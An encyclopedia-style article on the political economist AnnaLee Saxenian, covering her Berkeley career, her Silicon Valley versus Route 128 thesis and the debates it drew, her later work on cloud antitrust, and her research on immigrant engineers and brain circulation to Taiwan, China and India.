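# AnnaLee Saxenian: her career, her books on technology regions, and her deanship at Berkeley

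## Who is AnnaLee Saxenian, and how did she come to study technology regions?

AnnaLee Saxenian (born 1954) is an American political economist who studies why technology industries grow in some places and decline in others. Her best-known book, *Regional Advantage* (1994), compares Silicon Valley, the concentration of electronics and computer firms south of San Francisco, with the technology industry along Route 128, the highway around Boston. She argued that the Valley adapted better because its firms competed while sharing people, suppliers and know-how. *The New Argonauts* (2006) describes how immigrant engineers took the Valley's methods to Asia and Israel. She joined the faculty of the University of California, Berkeley, in 1989, was dean of its School of Information from 2004 to 2019, and retired in 2025.

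Saxenian's field is economic geography, which studies why particular kinds of work gather in particular places, why one town prospers while a similar one stagnates, and whether anyone can change a place's fortunes on purpose. *AnnaLee and the Argonauts*, a 2017 profile from the Armenian General Benevolent Union, traces her research to a similar interest in what makes cities, regions and countries rich or poor, and how those conditions can change. She took degrees in economics, political science and city planning, which approach these questions differently. An economist might start with the price of land and labour, while a political scientist is more likely to ask who organises the local firms, what rules they work under and whether they can act together when they need to. City planners have a practical stake in the answer because they have to find room for the houses and roads. Her training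 in all three subjects partly explains how she came to write about the microchip industry as a political scientist in a planning department.

Two terms recur in her work. An *industrial district* is a place where many specialised firms in related trades work close together and depend on one another. In nineteenth-century Sheffield, for example, one workshop might forge a knife blade, another grind it and another fit the handle. *Vertical integration* means that one firm does most stages of production itself instead of buying from specialists, as when a carmaker runs its own steelworks and glass plant.

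### Education and an early forecast

Saxenian grew up in Concord, a suburb of Boston, and graduated in economics from Williams College, Massachusetts, in 1976. She then spent two years lecturing at United College, part of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, an experience that helped turn her towards planning and economic development. In 1980 she finished a master's degree in city planning at Berkeley. According to her curriculum vitae, she next spent a year consulting for the United Nations Centre on Transnational Corporations in New York, then held teaching and research posts at MIT and Harvard while she worked towards a doctorate.

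Saxenian was writing about Silicon Valley well before her doctorate. *Silicon Chips and Spatial Structure* (1981), a working paper issued by Berkeley's Institute of Urban and Regional Development, examined the industrial basis of urban growth in Santa Clara County, the heart of the Valley. She also published a journal article, "The Urban Contradictions of Silicon Valley", in 1983. Later accounts of her career say that she wrongly predicted in these years that high costs would stop the region's growth. That prediction fits the work she was doing, and it was sensible, because firms have good reason to expand elsewhere when their workers can't afford houses and the roads fill up.

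The 1980s were a hard test of any such forecast. Saxenian reviewed the decade in *Institutions and the Growth of Silicon Valley*, a 1991 article in the *Berkeley Planning Journal*. The Valley's leading chipmakers fell into crisis in the middle of the decade under foreign competition, and the region lost some 30,000 jobs. Many observers, she wrote, expected it to go the way of Detroit and Pittsburgh. She did not say whether she had been one of them. Yet engineers founded more than 80 new semiconductor ventures in the region during the decade, computer systems makers replaced chipmakers as the leading sector, and by 1989 employment was back at its level before the recession. The region recovered even though traffic was getting worse and house prices were still climbing steeply.

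Meanwhile Route 128 foundered, which undermined the explanation from costs. Saxenian (1996) argued in *Inside-Out* that if congestion and high costs stopped a region's growth, Silicon Valley should have slowed before Route 128. Instead, Route 128 slowed first. Costs might still matter at the margin, but they could not explain why only one of the two regions recovered. Her search for a difference between them that could explain this became *Regional Advantage*.

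By 1985 Saxenian had already published a chapter asking whether Silicon Valley and Route 128 were "regional prototypes or historic exceptions", and in early 1989 she published an article on how business interests organised themselves in each. Her doctoral thesis of the same year, *The political economy of industrial adaptation in Silicon Valley*, earned her a PhD from MIT's political science department. As the titles show, her subject had shifted since 1981 from the growth of a county to the way an industry adapts. Her adviser was Charles Sabel, who researched past and present industrial districts and whose work on both she cites in the 1991 article. A scholarship from AGBU paid for extra fieldwork trips to the Valley, and she told the organisation that being at MIT, "a major engineering hub", had helped her understand how engineers think.

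Saxenian also studied Cambridge, England. In the 1980s, officials in many countries believed they could create their own Silicon Valley with a research university, a science park and some venture capital (money invested in young, risky firms in return for a share of them). Saxenian called this the "high-tech recipe". Cambridge had all the ingredients, but she judged that it had failed to produce substantial or self-sustaining high-technology growth. This one case is enough to show that the ingredients do not guarantee such growth, but not to identify what is missing. Her verdict may also have been premature, since the chip designer Arm started in Cambridge in 1990.

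By the 1991 article, Saxenian had a candidate for the missing element. She argued that the Valley was best understood as an industrial district of the kind the economist Alfred Marshall described in the nineteenth century. Her example was chipmaking machinery. Engineers left semiconductor companies to start independent firms that built diffusion ovens, testers and other equipment and sold it to any company that wanted it. A new chipmaker could therefore buy its tools from a nearby specialist instead of paying to develop them, and the specialist could spread the cost of designing each machine over many customers. Small firms could survive without vertical integration because other firms in the region supplied what a large company would have had to provide for itself.

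Saxenian later became known as an admirer of the Valley, but she sounds worried by the end of the article. Its closing pages list things that could go wrong, most of them the kind a political scientist would worry about. Engineers changed jobs so often that no single firm had much reason to pay for training, since a rival would soon get the benefit. Only the largest companies could meet the membership terms of Sematech, a manufacturing research consortium partly funded by the federal government, and just 14 of roughly 300 American semiconductor producers belonged. When a trade agreement with Japan set a minimum price for memory chips, the large chipmakers gained for a while, but the Valley's computer makers ran short of parts. Local firms began serious talks about a shared factory only after more than a year of near-crisis, and nothing seemed to come of the talks.

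Housing and traffic are also on the list, so she still thought costs could hurt the Valley. In the early forecast she had treated them as a ceiling on growth, but she now saw them as a shared problem that no company could solve alone and that the region had no public body to deal with. She proposed local forums where firms and governments could plan for training, research, transport and housing without taking away the independence that made the firms inventive. She later played some part in an effort of this kind, advising Joint Venture: Silicon Valley, a regional civic group, and giving the keynote address at its leadership council's annual meeting in 1994.

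### Appointments, advisory work and honours

Saxenian joined Berkeley's Department of City and Regional Planning in 1989 and rose from assistant to full professor. She spent 1999–2000 as a visiting professor at Stanford's Institute for Economic Policy Research, and in 2000 took a second Berkeley appointment, in what was then the School of Information Management and Systems. She became the school's dean in 2004 and served three terms.

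Saxenian advised many public bodies and other organisations on technology regions, including the U.S. Office of Technology Assessment, the California legislature, Japan's industry ministry, the Basque Technology Park in Spain and a Massachusetts group that promoted technology growth. In 2009 she joined the advisory committee for the social, behavioural and economic sciences at the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much of American academic research. According to *AnnaLee Anno Saxenian*, a profile from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, she chaired the committee from 2011 to 2014. The profile also lists her as a member, from 2013 to 2016, of the Academic Advisory Board that Apple had set up for its supplier responsibility programme.

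The Association of American Publishers gave *Regional Advantage* its 1994 award for the best professional and scholarly book in business and management. In 2016, *Planning* magazine named Saxenian one of the five leading academic scholars of planning in the United States. When she stepped down as dean in 2019, she received the Berkeley Citation, one of the university's highest honours. The award was "for distinguished achievement and notable service to the University", according to her profile from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization.

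Saxenian retired from Berkeley in 2025, after 36 years. Many profiles of her are out of date. UNIDO still lists her as a professor in the School of Information, and ITIF still lists her as the school's dean, a post she left in 2019.

### The AI100 panel

Saxenian also served on the panel that wrote "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", a widely noticed forecast published in September 2016. The report looked at eight areas of life in a typical North American city, including work. Its 17-member panel was the first for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that began in 2014. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, describe AI100 as a periodic assessment of the field and its effects on society, meant to run for a century. A standing committee appoints a new panel of experts every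 five years.

The panel was fairly cautious about work. The AI100 report's section *Employment and Workplace* forecast that AI would probably replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term, and that change would come gradually, often without a sharp break. AI would also create jobs, but these would be harder to imagine in advance than the existing jobs people might lose. The panel also expected AI to move into professional services that machines had never performed. The university's announcement, Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*, was more dramatic and described "rapid changes" in the economy, so the report is the better source for the forecast.

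None of this can be taken as Saxenian's personal view, because the Stanford library's record of the report, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *AI100 Study Panel Report 2016*, credits the text to the whole panel, chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone, and does not assign passages to individual members. The panel included at least one specialist on technology and employment, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The closest thing to her own statement on AI is a passing remark in a 2017 profile by AGBU. She named artificial intelligence and digital activism among the new fields whose graduates could work anywhere in the world, and added that the world needed technologists "who prioritize ethical and social concerns in technical design". She was speaking as a dean encouraging prospective students, and made no forecast about AI or jobs.

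## Why did Silicon Valley outgrow Route 128, and does her explanation hold?

In *Regional Advantage*, Saxenian tried to explain why Silicon Valley had so far outgrown Route 128 by 1990. Both regions had grown up on university research and postwar military spending, and in 1975 they had roughly the same number of technology jobs. In the 1980s, the Valley's chipmakers lost ground to foreign competitors, while Boston's makers of minicomputers (machines smaller than a mainframe, which a laboratory or department could share) lost customers to workstations and personal computers. The Valley recovered quickly, but Route 128 did not. *Inside-Out*, the 1996 article that condenses the book's argument, gives the main figures.

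| Measure | Silicon Valley | Route 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology jobs added, 1975–1990 | about 150,000 | about 50,000 |
| Electronics exports, 1990 | over $11 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Firms among the 100 fastest-growing in US electronics, 1990 | 39 | 4 |
| Sales, by 1990, of public companies founded in the 1980s | over $22 billion | $2 billion |
| Venture capital received in the 1980s (northern California; Massachusetts) | $9 billion | about $3 billion |

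Besides high costs, Saxenian ruled out taxes, because the rates hardly differed. She also ruled out the shift of routine manufacturing to cheaper places, because firms in both regions had been doing that since the 1960s. Military spending is a stronger explanation, since Route 128 depended on it more heavily. But the Massachusetts electronics industry began to decline in 1984, while the value of its main military contracts was still rising. The military cuts came later in the decade, so they probably widened the gap between the regions but didn't start it.

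Saxenian conducted more than one hundred interviews for the book. In the article, she combined interviews with federal employment counts, trade-press rankings and company accounts, and built her argument around matched pairs of firms. The interviews have an obvious bias. In the article, the interviewees she quoted about life at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), Route 128's largest civilian employer, had gone to work for Californian companies or for DEC's own laboratory in Palo Alto. They knew both regions, but they had chosen California.

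### How know-how moves between firms

Her explanation starts with people changing jobs. Saxenian reported in her 1991 article that annual staff turnover at small Valley technology firms averaged close to 60 per cent in the 1970s. Engineers who left took their skills with them and kept their contacts with former colleagues. Many of these colleagues had met at Fairchild Semiconductor. At an industry conference in 1969, fewer than two dozen of the 400 people present had never worked there. Former colleagues kept talking after they became competitors. One executive described regular calls from people at other firms asking whether he had run into a particular technical problem, and an answer could save them months.

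Some of those who left founded companies, often with money and advice from engineers who had done the same. Some of these companies were the specialist suppliers that small chipmakers relied on. Open standards then made the suppliers more useful. If a computer maker publishes its machine's specifications, any supplier can design a part to fit, and the maker can choose the best one. The Defense Department had also encouraged sharing. It required free licences for government work on inventions it had helped to fund, and it often wanted a second supplier for important parts, so the original maker had to hand over details of its production process.

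This matters most when a company fails. Its engineers find work nearby, its suppliers have other customers, and much of its knowledge stays in use. Saxenian called this a regional network-based system, one that can adapt even if many of its firms cannot.

Saxenian called Route 128 an independent firm-based system. Its large companies designed and made most of their own components, expected loyalty and kept their knowledge to themselves. DEC alone had almost 20 per cent of the region's high-technology jobs in 1990, and it treated people who left as outcasts. When such a company misjudges the market, there are few independent suppliers or young firms to make up for the loss. Saxenian thought the system had worked well while markets were stable and technology changed slowly, because large integrated firms could produce cheaply at scale. She argued that it was at a disadvantage when products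 went out of date in a couple of years.

*Technological change and regional restructuring in Boston's route 128 area* supports the description of Boston, finding no tradition there of close communication between specialised firms. Numbers on vertical integration are harder to find. Saxenian used sales per employee, reasoning that a firm that buys in its parts needs fewer staff for the same sales. Apple's figure for 1990 was $382,600 and DEC's was $104,400. But the figure for Hewlett-Packard (HP), one of her model Valley firms, was $143,800, not far above the $128,700 for Prime, a Route 128 minicomputer maker. A company with collapsing sales will also score badly, however it organises production.

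### Apollo and Sun

Apollo Computer and Sun Microsystems best illustrate Saxenian's argument. Apollo, on Route 128, pioneered the engineering workstation, a powerful computer for a single engineer, in 1980. Sun started in the Valley two years later, with a product that most accounts describe as inferior. Apollo's founder, William Poduska, had helped found Prime and brought his management team from there. Apollo wrote its own operating system and designed its own central processor, which made its machines incompatible with everyone else's. Sun's founders, all in their twenties, doubted that customers would accept a workstation custom-designed by graduate students. They adopted UNIX, an existing operating system, published their specifications and bought nearly all their components.

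Sun could therefore put its effort into design. In its first five years it brought out four generations of major products and doubled the performance customers got per dollar each year, and it sold its workstations for half the price of Apollo's. Sun's published specifications made copying easier, but by the time a rival had copied one model, Sun was selling the next. Apollo fell behind in 1987 and ranked fourth in the industry when HP bought it in 1989, while Sun led with sales of more than $3 billion.

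It is unclear how much of this was due to location. Jeffrey Kalb, an engineer who had left DEC to found a company in the Valley, told Saxenian that a small firm on Route 128 could get chips and disk drives eventually. But he thought being in the Valley might bring a product to market 20 to 30 per cent faster, which was a lot in that business. Apollo's experience suggests that location mattered less. MIPS, a Valley firm, offered Apollo an advanced processor in the mid-1980s, so distance did not stop Apollo from buying one. Apollo turned it down and committed 30 per cent of its research budget to developing its own, which proved no faster than the chip it could have bought two years earlier. Saxenian would answer that Apollo's managers had learned self-sufficiency from the companies around them, but a sceptic can reasonably call it one firm's bad decision.

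DEC is a better test because it operated in both regions. Tom Furlong, who ran workstation development for DEC in Massachusetts and then in Palo Alto, said the same job took twice as long in the east and needed many more people, because there he had to use DEC's internal suppliers. The employer was the same in both places, but the distance from headquarters was not. Another Palo Alto engineer, Joe DeNucci, said his group had cherished being far from headquarters and its endless meetings. Engineers at a remote laboratory in Texas might have had the same freedom.

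IBM also had sites on both coasts. *Why is Silicon Valley Silicon Valley?*, a 2025 blog post, reproduces J. Zhang's counts of start-ups that received venture capital between 1992 and 2001, grouped by where the founders had come from. IBM's western sites produced far more start-ups than its eastern ones, while Stanford and Berkeley produced about as many as MIT and Harvard. The difference within IBM fits Saxenian's account, and the similarity between the universities is evidence against the idea that they were the source of the Valley's advantage.

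### Did the technology come first?

Martin Kenney and Urs von Burg offered a simpler explanation in 1999. They attributed the divergence to path dependence, in which early events shape later outcomes even after the original causes have gone. Silicon Valley began with semiconductors, which have far more uses than the minicomputers in which Route 128 specialised. After William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, moved to Palo Alto, each generation of chip companies produced more start-ups and opportunities. Kenney and von Burg also wanted to analyse established firms separately from the investors and business services that support new ones.

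Saxenian (1999), in *Comment on Kenney and von Burg, 'Technology, Entrepreneurship and Path Dependence'*, called both arguments "deeply flawed". She objected mainly that they named no mechanism by which an early technology could determine a whole region's fate. Route 128 also had chip expertise, at Analog Devices and at DEC, which developed the state-of-the-art Alpha processor. In the 1950s it had Transitron, an early semiconductor firm that lost its lead to Fairchild. She thought the idea of separating old firms from new would bewilder anyone who had worked in the Valley, where people moved constantly between the two and engineers at large companies invested their own money in start-ups.

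Saxenian's best example is computer networking. Boston had many networking start-ups with good software and hardware skills, and some of them were ahead in the market. But by the mid-1990s the Valley's Cisco, 3Com and Ascend dominated the industry. Poor starting technology doesn't easily explain Boston's defeat, but her own explanation is also less secure than the example. She wrote that Cabletron was late to market "most likely" because it was secretive and made everything itself, yet Chipcom, which had deliberately organised itself as an open, networked company, lost too. Perhaps a single firm can't use the Valley's methods outside the Valley, or perhaps openness mattered less than she believed.

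Saxenian and Kenney and von Burg are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. In Saxenian's history, the Valley's habits began with a few early companies and people, including Fairchild and the Stanford engineering dean Frederick Terman, and later generations inherited them. That is also path dependence, but in ways of working rather than in products. They disagree mainly about whether a region can change course. Saxenian thought it could if its managers changed how they worked, and she objected that Kenney and von Burg left places like Boston with little hope.

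Route 128 did revive to some extent. CommonWealth Beacon's *How Massachusetts got its groove back* later found high-technology firms thriving there, including a 1,100-person Sun operation in Chelmsford, where Apollo had been based. The revival counts against strong versions of technological lock-in. It would support Saxenian's explanation only if Boston's firms had become more open first.

### Did the law come first?

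Employers everywhere dislike losing good engineers to rivals, yet Valley firms put up with it. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco has pointed out that citing culture as the reason only raises the question of what underlies that culture. Saxenian noticed that companies in the two regions used the courts differently. She wrote that the Route 128 firm Data General "repeatedly sued competitors and former employees", while most Valley firms came to accept high turnover as a cost of business, in a passage quoted in Providence Business News' *Noncompete-clause tyranny*.

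In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, Gilson (1999) traced the difference to the law on non-compete covenants, contract terms that bar an employee from joining or founding a rival for a set time. Massachusetts, like most states at the time, enforced them, but California did not. California's rule dates from the 1870s, so the habits of electronics engineers cannot have produced it. On this view, Valley employers tolerated job-hopping because they could not easily stop it, and the culture developed as a result.

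If the law matters most, computer engineers should change jobs just as often in Los Angeles and San Diego as in Silicon Valley, but if local culture matters more, they should change jobs more often in the Valley. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, a 2005 working paper by Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer that became a journal article in 2006, tested this with the Current Population Survey, a monthly federal survey of American households. Since 1994, its interviewers have asked people with jobs whether they still work for the employer they named a month earlier. The study covered men with at least four years of college who lived in metropolitan areas with computer clusters from 1994 to 2001. Its computer-industry sample had 2,972 men and 8,966 month-to-month observations.

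In an average month, 1.95 per cent of these men changed employer. Living in Silicon Valley, which the economists defined broadly enough to include San Francisco and Oakland, added 0.8 percentage points, an increase of about 40 per cent. So the job-hopping was real and had continued past the period Saxenian studied. But when they also accounted for living anywhere in California, the extra Silicon Valley effect disappeared, and living in the state added 1.1 points. Los Angeles and San Diego had rates much like the Valley's, as one would expect if Gilson's explanation were right.

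The result changes if one counts only moves from one computer firm to another, which carry know-how to a competitor. About 0.9 per cent of the men made such a move in an average month. The rate was nearly twice as high in Silicon Valley but showed no clear increase in the other Californian areas, which favours Saxenian's explanation. Fallick and colleagues were wary of this result because industry codes may fit the Valley's computer cluster better than that of Los Angeles, where related firms may be classified under other industries.

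The comparison with Massachusetts matters most for *Regional Advantage*, but it was inconclusive. The estimate for Massachusetts was lower than for California, but so imprecise that the economists could not rule out equal rates. Outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, although the same law covered them. The law alone therefore does not produce job-hopping, though it may permit it in industries where people have a strong reason to move. The survey also had no information about contracts, so it could not show whether non-compete covenants had stopped anyone from changing jobs.

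The same paper includes a simple model of when job-hopping helps a region. Suppose *g* suppliers each try to design the same component, and the quality of each design is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, γ. The expected quality of the best design is γ*g*/(*g* + 1). With one supplier it is half the maximum, with four it is 80 per cent, and with nine it is 90 per cent. The winner hires the losers' engineers and supplies the whole district.

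However, frequent job moves weaken the incentive to pay for training. In the model, adding suppliers is still worthwhile as long as workers who move keep more than (*g* − 1)/(3*g* − 1) of the value they create in the new job, a threshold that never exceeds one third. Job-hopping can therefore leave a region better off even though it discourages training, and the gain is largest where the results of innovation are valuable and hard to predict. This may be why the effect appears in computers and not in other industries.

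### What a comparison of two regions can show

Comparing two regions is a good way to rule out explanations, and Saxenian used it well for this. Anything the regions had in common, such as a great research university, cannot by itself explain why they diverged, and neither can a cost disadvantage that fell on the winner. The method is much weaker at choosing among the remaining differences, because Silicon Valley and Route 128 differed at once in their business culture, their law, their first products and the importance of their largest employer. Saxenian also knew which region had won when she decided which differences to emphasise. The DEC and IBM comparisons and the job-hopping data help because they hold something fixed, but none of them isolates culture.

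Taylor and Carlone (2001) noted in *Silicon Communication* that Saxenian also did not explain in detail how the culture of a region and the cultures of its companies shape each other, or where either came from. Their origin matters to anyone who wants to copy the Valley, because a state legislature can change the law if the Valley's habits came mainly from that, but it is much less clear what a government could do if they came from a shared past at Fairchild. The safest reading of the evidence is that Saxenian described an important difference between the regions, and that California's law probably helped to sustain it. Her stronger claim, that the organisation of firms was the main cause of the divergence, is plausible but unproven.

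### Large firms and the cloud

The Valley later became home to some of the largest companies in the world, which is hard to reconcile with a theory based on small firms and open networks. Madrigal (2020) asked Saxenian about this for an article in *The Atlantic*, *Why Silicon Valley Is Abandoning the Culture That Assured Its Success*. She replied by email that praise for small, innovative firms was giving way to "more and more justifications for bigness", especially from large companies that faced antitrust action and needed to defend their scale. She was describing the companies' arguments and did not concede that they were right.

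Madrigal thought that innovation might have changed, at least in software. Few start-ups could now expect to remain independent, so investors usually got their money back when a large company bought the firm. This affects the mechanism described in *Regional Advantage*, because an engineer may still leave to start a company, but if the old employer or one of its rivals buys it, the know-how ends up back inside a large company. But the Valley has always had big companies. The historian Margaret O'Mara points out in *The Code* that Lockheed's missile division was the Valley's largest employer from the 1950s into the 1980s.

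Saxenian took up the question with Gerald Berk, a political scientist at the University of Oregon. For *Architectures of Participation* (Berk and Saxenian 2022), they spent two years interviewing developers, lawyers, managers and others who worked on data systems for cloud computing, in which customers rent storage and processing power over the internet. They contrasted Amazon with another giant. In 2015, Amazon had copied the open-source code of a search engine, Elasticsearch, into its own paid service, and it was reportedly soon earning more from Elasticsearch than the company that had created it. At least eight open-source database companies later restricted their licences to prevent such copying.

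Google, by contrast, gave Kubernetes, its system for running software across different clouds, to a non-profit foundation in 2015. Two years later, about 1,500 new contributors joined the project, and developers were changing the code every 25 minutes on average. Much of this evidence comes from a Google vice-president, and the number of changes measures activity better than quality. Google also had a commercial motive for openness, because it was trying to catch up with Amazon.

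Berk and Saxenian (2023), in *Rethinking Antitrust for the Cloud Era*, argued that antitrust law should push the platforms towards Google's model rather than aim to reduce their power over independent database companies. It could do this by making partnerships more attractive than mergers and by giving open-source foundations a role. In the 2022 essay they had warned that breaking up large firms could damage useful connections inside them without encouraging any outside. Others put more weight on power. Vogel (2023), introducing the journal issue that carried their article, argued that constraining market power could make both politics and markets more competitive. Ramzanali (2026), in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, called for regulating the cloud as an essential utility, and put Amazon's share of revenue at 29 per cent, Microsoft's at 20 and Google's at 13.

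The cloud work does not overturn the 1994 thesis, which always allowed for large firms. Saxenian praised HP for buying from local specialists and forming alliances with them. Google now resembles HP, and Amazon resembles DEC. But open-source developers can work together from anywhere, so proximity matters less than it did in the earlier argument. Also, the Route 128 companies that kept to themselves did badly in the market, whereas Amazon has prospered in a fast-changing industry, and Berk and Saxenian look to public policy to steer it towards openness. In a study of the business model of cloud and AI companies, Tan (2025) describes an intensifying drive for scale and for more physical and financial assets. Tan was not testing *Regional Advantage*, but if the trend continues, engineers who leave a large firm will find it harder to compete with that firm, even if they can change jobs freely.

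## What did she find about immigrant engineers, and has it held up?

By 1990, about a third of the scientists and engineers in Silicon Valley's technology industries were immigrants. Two-thirds of these came from Asia, most of them Chinese (including Taiwanese) or Indian. Few could have come a generation earlier, because until 1965 American law allowed Taiwan, like most Asian countries, no more than 100 immigrant visas a year. In 1965, 47 scientists and engineers moved from Taiwan to the United States. In 1967, after Congress had changed the law, 1,321 did.

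In *Silicon Valley's New Immigrant Entrepreneurs*, a report for the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), Saxenian (1999) looked at the companies that immigrant engineers ran. The American debate had mostly been about whether these engineers took jobs from natives or faced invisible barriers to promotion.

### Counting the founders

Saxenian had no list of founders, so she used a commercial database of 11,443 technology firms started in the Valley between 1980 and 1998. She counted those whose chief executive had a Chinese or Indian surname and found 2,775, or 24 per cent. Chinese executives ran 2,001 of them and Indians 774. In 1998 these companies had $16.8 billion in sales and 58,282 employees, or 17 per cent of the sales and 14 per cent of the jobs at all the firms in the database. Chinese and Indian executives ran 13 per cent of the firms started in the early 1980s and 29 per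 cent of those started from 1995 to 1998.

Counting surnames wrongly includes some Americans with Chinese or Indian surnames, though Saxenian thought there were few of them among the region's engineers. She worried more about the immigrant founders it missed. It would miss a company like Qume, which David Lee started after leaving Xerox in 1973 because it had hired a less experienced outsider as his boss. Investors would back Qume only if Lee hired a president who was not Asian. Census figures gave a much lower estimate, with Chinese and Indian people making up only about 8 per cent of the self-employed people running incorporated technology businesses in the Valley in 1990. Saxenian rejected this measure because founders who take outside money often become employees of their own companies. She was probably right, but the estimate varies from 8 to 24 per cent depending on the definition used.

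More than a third of the Chinese-run firms were wholesalers, mostly small businesses selling computers and parts from Taiwan. Saxenian thought the immigrants' firms were at least as productive as others because the Chinese-run ones had sales of $317,555 per employee, against $242,105 for all firms. But a wholesaler can have large sales with few staff because it resells expensive goods. The count also did not show that immigrants were more likely than other engineers to start companies, since the latest reliable workforce figures were eight years old.

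*America's New Immigrant Entrepreneurs* (Wadhwa, Saxenian and colleagues, 2007) used a better method and covered the whole country. Students at Duke University telephoned engineering and technology companies founded between 1995 and 2005 and asked whether any key founder, meaning the chief executive or the head of technology, was an immigrant. Of the 4,589 companies they tried, 2,054 answered, and 25.3 per cent of those said yes, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. In Silicon Valley the figure was 52.4 per cent. The researchers estimated that immigrant-founded companies across the country had $52 billion in sales and 450,000 workers in 2005. This count is generous, because a company with one immigrant among several key founders contributes all its jobs to the total.

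The study also compared its results for the Valley with those of 1999. The share of firms with Indian founders had risen from 7 to 15.5 per cent, while the Chinese share had fallen from 17 to 12.8 per cent. Part of that fall may be because the new database left out companies with fewer than 20 employees, which would have removed many of the small Chinese-run wholesalers.

### From brain drain to brain circulation

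Countries that lose their engineers to richer ones call it a brain drain, because they pay for an education that benefits another country. Saxenian thought this view was becoming outdated. She described a "brain circulation" in which skilled migrants move and do business between two countries, so that both gain know-how. Some go home for good. Others stay in California but find suppliers in their home country, advise its government or invest in its start-ups. She did not invent the phrase, which was already in the title of a National Science Foundation brief that her 1999 report cites.

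The figures she took from that brief cover foreigners who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in 1990 and 1991, and the share who stayed in America varied widely by country. About four years later, 88 per cent of the Chinese and 79 per cent of the Indians were still working in the United States, so China and India were still losing most of these graduates. The share was 42 per cent for the Taiwanese, 13 per cent for the Japanese and 11 per cent for the South Koreans.

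A second PPIC study surveyed migrants about their ties to home. PPIC's *Silicon Valley's Skilled Immigrants Becoming Agents Of Global Economic Change, Survey Finds* (2002) reports answers from nearly 2,300 members of 17 immigrant professional associations, 88 per cent of them born abroad. Half of those running start-ups had set up a subsidiary, joint venture or other operation in their home country. Among all foreign-born respondents, 82 per cent shared information about technology with colleagues there, 40 per cent had helped arrange business contracts and 18 per cent had invested their own money in start-ups or venture funds.

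These figures are probably too high for immigrant engineers in general. Some of the Valley's immigrant associations existed partly to promote business with Asia, so their members were likely to have business ties there. Respondents also reported many more plans than actions. About three-quarters of the Indian and Chinese professionals said they would consider starting a business in their native country, but saying so did not commit them to doing it.

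### The new Argonauts

In *The New Argonauts*, Saxenian turned these findings into an account of how new technology regions develop. The title compares the migrants to the Greeks who sailed with Jason in search of the Golden Fleece. The process starts when foreign students earn American engineering degrees and take jobs in the Valley, where they learn both the technology and how people raise money, recruit staff and start companies.

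An immigrant engineer also makes contacts, many of them with other immigrants. Saxenian's 1999 report lists 13 Chinese and Indian professional associations in the Valley. The associations taught members how to write a business plan, introduced them to investors and put them in touch with older founders. Exclusion was one reason immigrants formed them. In a 1991 survey, two-thirds of the region's Asian professionals in private companies said race limited promotion to management. Saxenian found no significant difference in pay between Asians and whites in similar jobs, but Asians were less likely to be managers than their education would suggest.

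Later, the engineer starts or funds a company in his home country. He knows what the Valley's firms need and which parts of the work they would rather buy than do. His company can therefore specialise in one stage of production and sell to those firms instead of competing with them.

Her main example is Hsinchu, a city south-west of Taipei. Taiwan's government was active there from the start. Its Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) licensed a chipmaking process from the American company RCA in 1976 and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. A science park opened nearby in 1980. *The Silicon Valley-Hsinchu Connection* credits ITRI with ambitious technology transfer while also encouraging private investment in new firms. Saxenian thought the debate over whether the state or the market deserved the credit distracted people from how firms organised production.

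Hsinchu's speciality became making chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), founded in 1987, did nothing else. It gave the Valley's small chip designers, who could not afford their own factories, access to advanced manufacturing. TSMC kept improving to meet the demands of these customers' new designs. Taiwanese engineers with experience in both places helped the two sides work together. In Brookings' *Brain Circulation*, Saxenian wrote that communities like theirs provide the "shared information, contacts, and trust" that local producers need in a global economy.

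This is much like the network-based system of *Regional Advantage*, but with some suppliers across the Pacific. It also weakens part of that book's argument. If a designer in California can work closely with a factory in Taiwan, being near suppliers matters less than she had thought, at least for people who already know each other.

### Building institutions far from the centre

A region with no technology companies has little to attract venture capital, and without venture capital it is hard to start technology companies. In *Venture Capital in the "Periphery"*, a Roepke Lecture in economic geography, Saxenian and Sabel (2008) used the case of Taiwan to try to explain how a region can escape this trap.

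Saxenian and Sabel described venture capital as a way of searching for people who can solve part of a problem that a firm cannot solve alone. Venture capitalists look systematically for such people, fund them and help their companies grow until they can design products jointly with firms elsewhere. Migrants are well placed to do this because they know what companies abroad need and who at home might supply it. Saxenian and Sabel thought this mattered more than any technology the migrants brought home.

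The migrants also worked with officials to change local rules and institutions. Taiwan had no tradition of this kind of investing, and in the early 1980s its government introduced tax incentives to encourage it. In Saxenian's account, a country can start with one institution that works, which others may copy, without first reforming its whole economy. But Taiwan had capable officials who wanted the migrants' advice, so the argument is less useful to a country whose officials don't want it.

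The other countries in the book developed differently. In the 2002 survey, 75 per cent of Chinese professionals named access to China's huge domestic market as a reason for doing business there. Indian professionals mostly named India's skilled labour (85 per cent) and low wages (73 per cent). Indian engineers in the Valley therefore tended to connect American companies with programmers in India, and worked at more of a distance than the Taiwanese did. In Israel, a returning engineer, Dov Frohman, set up a design centre for Intel in 1974, and in 1993 the government put $100 million into its Yozma programme to attract foreign venture capital.

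### Were the returnees the cause?

Martin Kenney, who had already disagreed with Saxenian about Route 128, challenged this thesis too. In 2013, he, Dan Breznitz and Michael Murphree argued that local entrepreneurs and policymakers, not returnees, had launched the information technology industries of Taiwan, China and India, and that returnees became important later, when the industries were already growing. China's Huawei and India's Tata Consultancy Services fit this description. In *The Indian Returnee Paradox*, Wadhwa, Saxenian and colleagues (2026) accept the point for China and India but dispute it for Taiwan, where they say returnees were critical in establishing the first institutions and technology.

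TSMC shows how hard it is to divide the credit. ITRI provided the first technology and staff, a government fund put up almost half the money, and the Dutch company Philips contributed more than a quarter, plus more technology. The founder, Morris Chang, had spent most of his career at Texas Instruments, so he had not learned the business in Silicon Valley. He was not really a returnee either, since he was born on the Chinese mainland and had never lived in Taiwan before the government recruited him in 1985. The company drew on state policy, a multinational, local engineers and a migrant's experience, and it might well have failed if any one of them had been missing.

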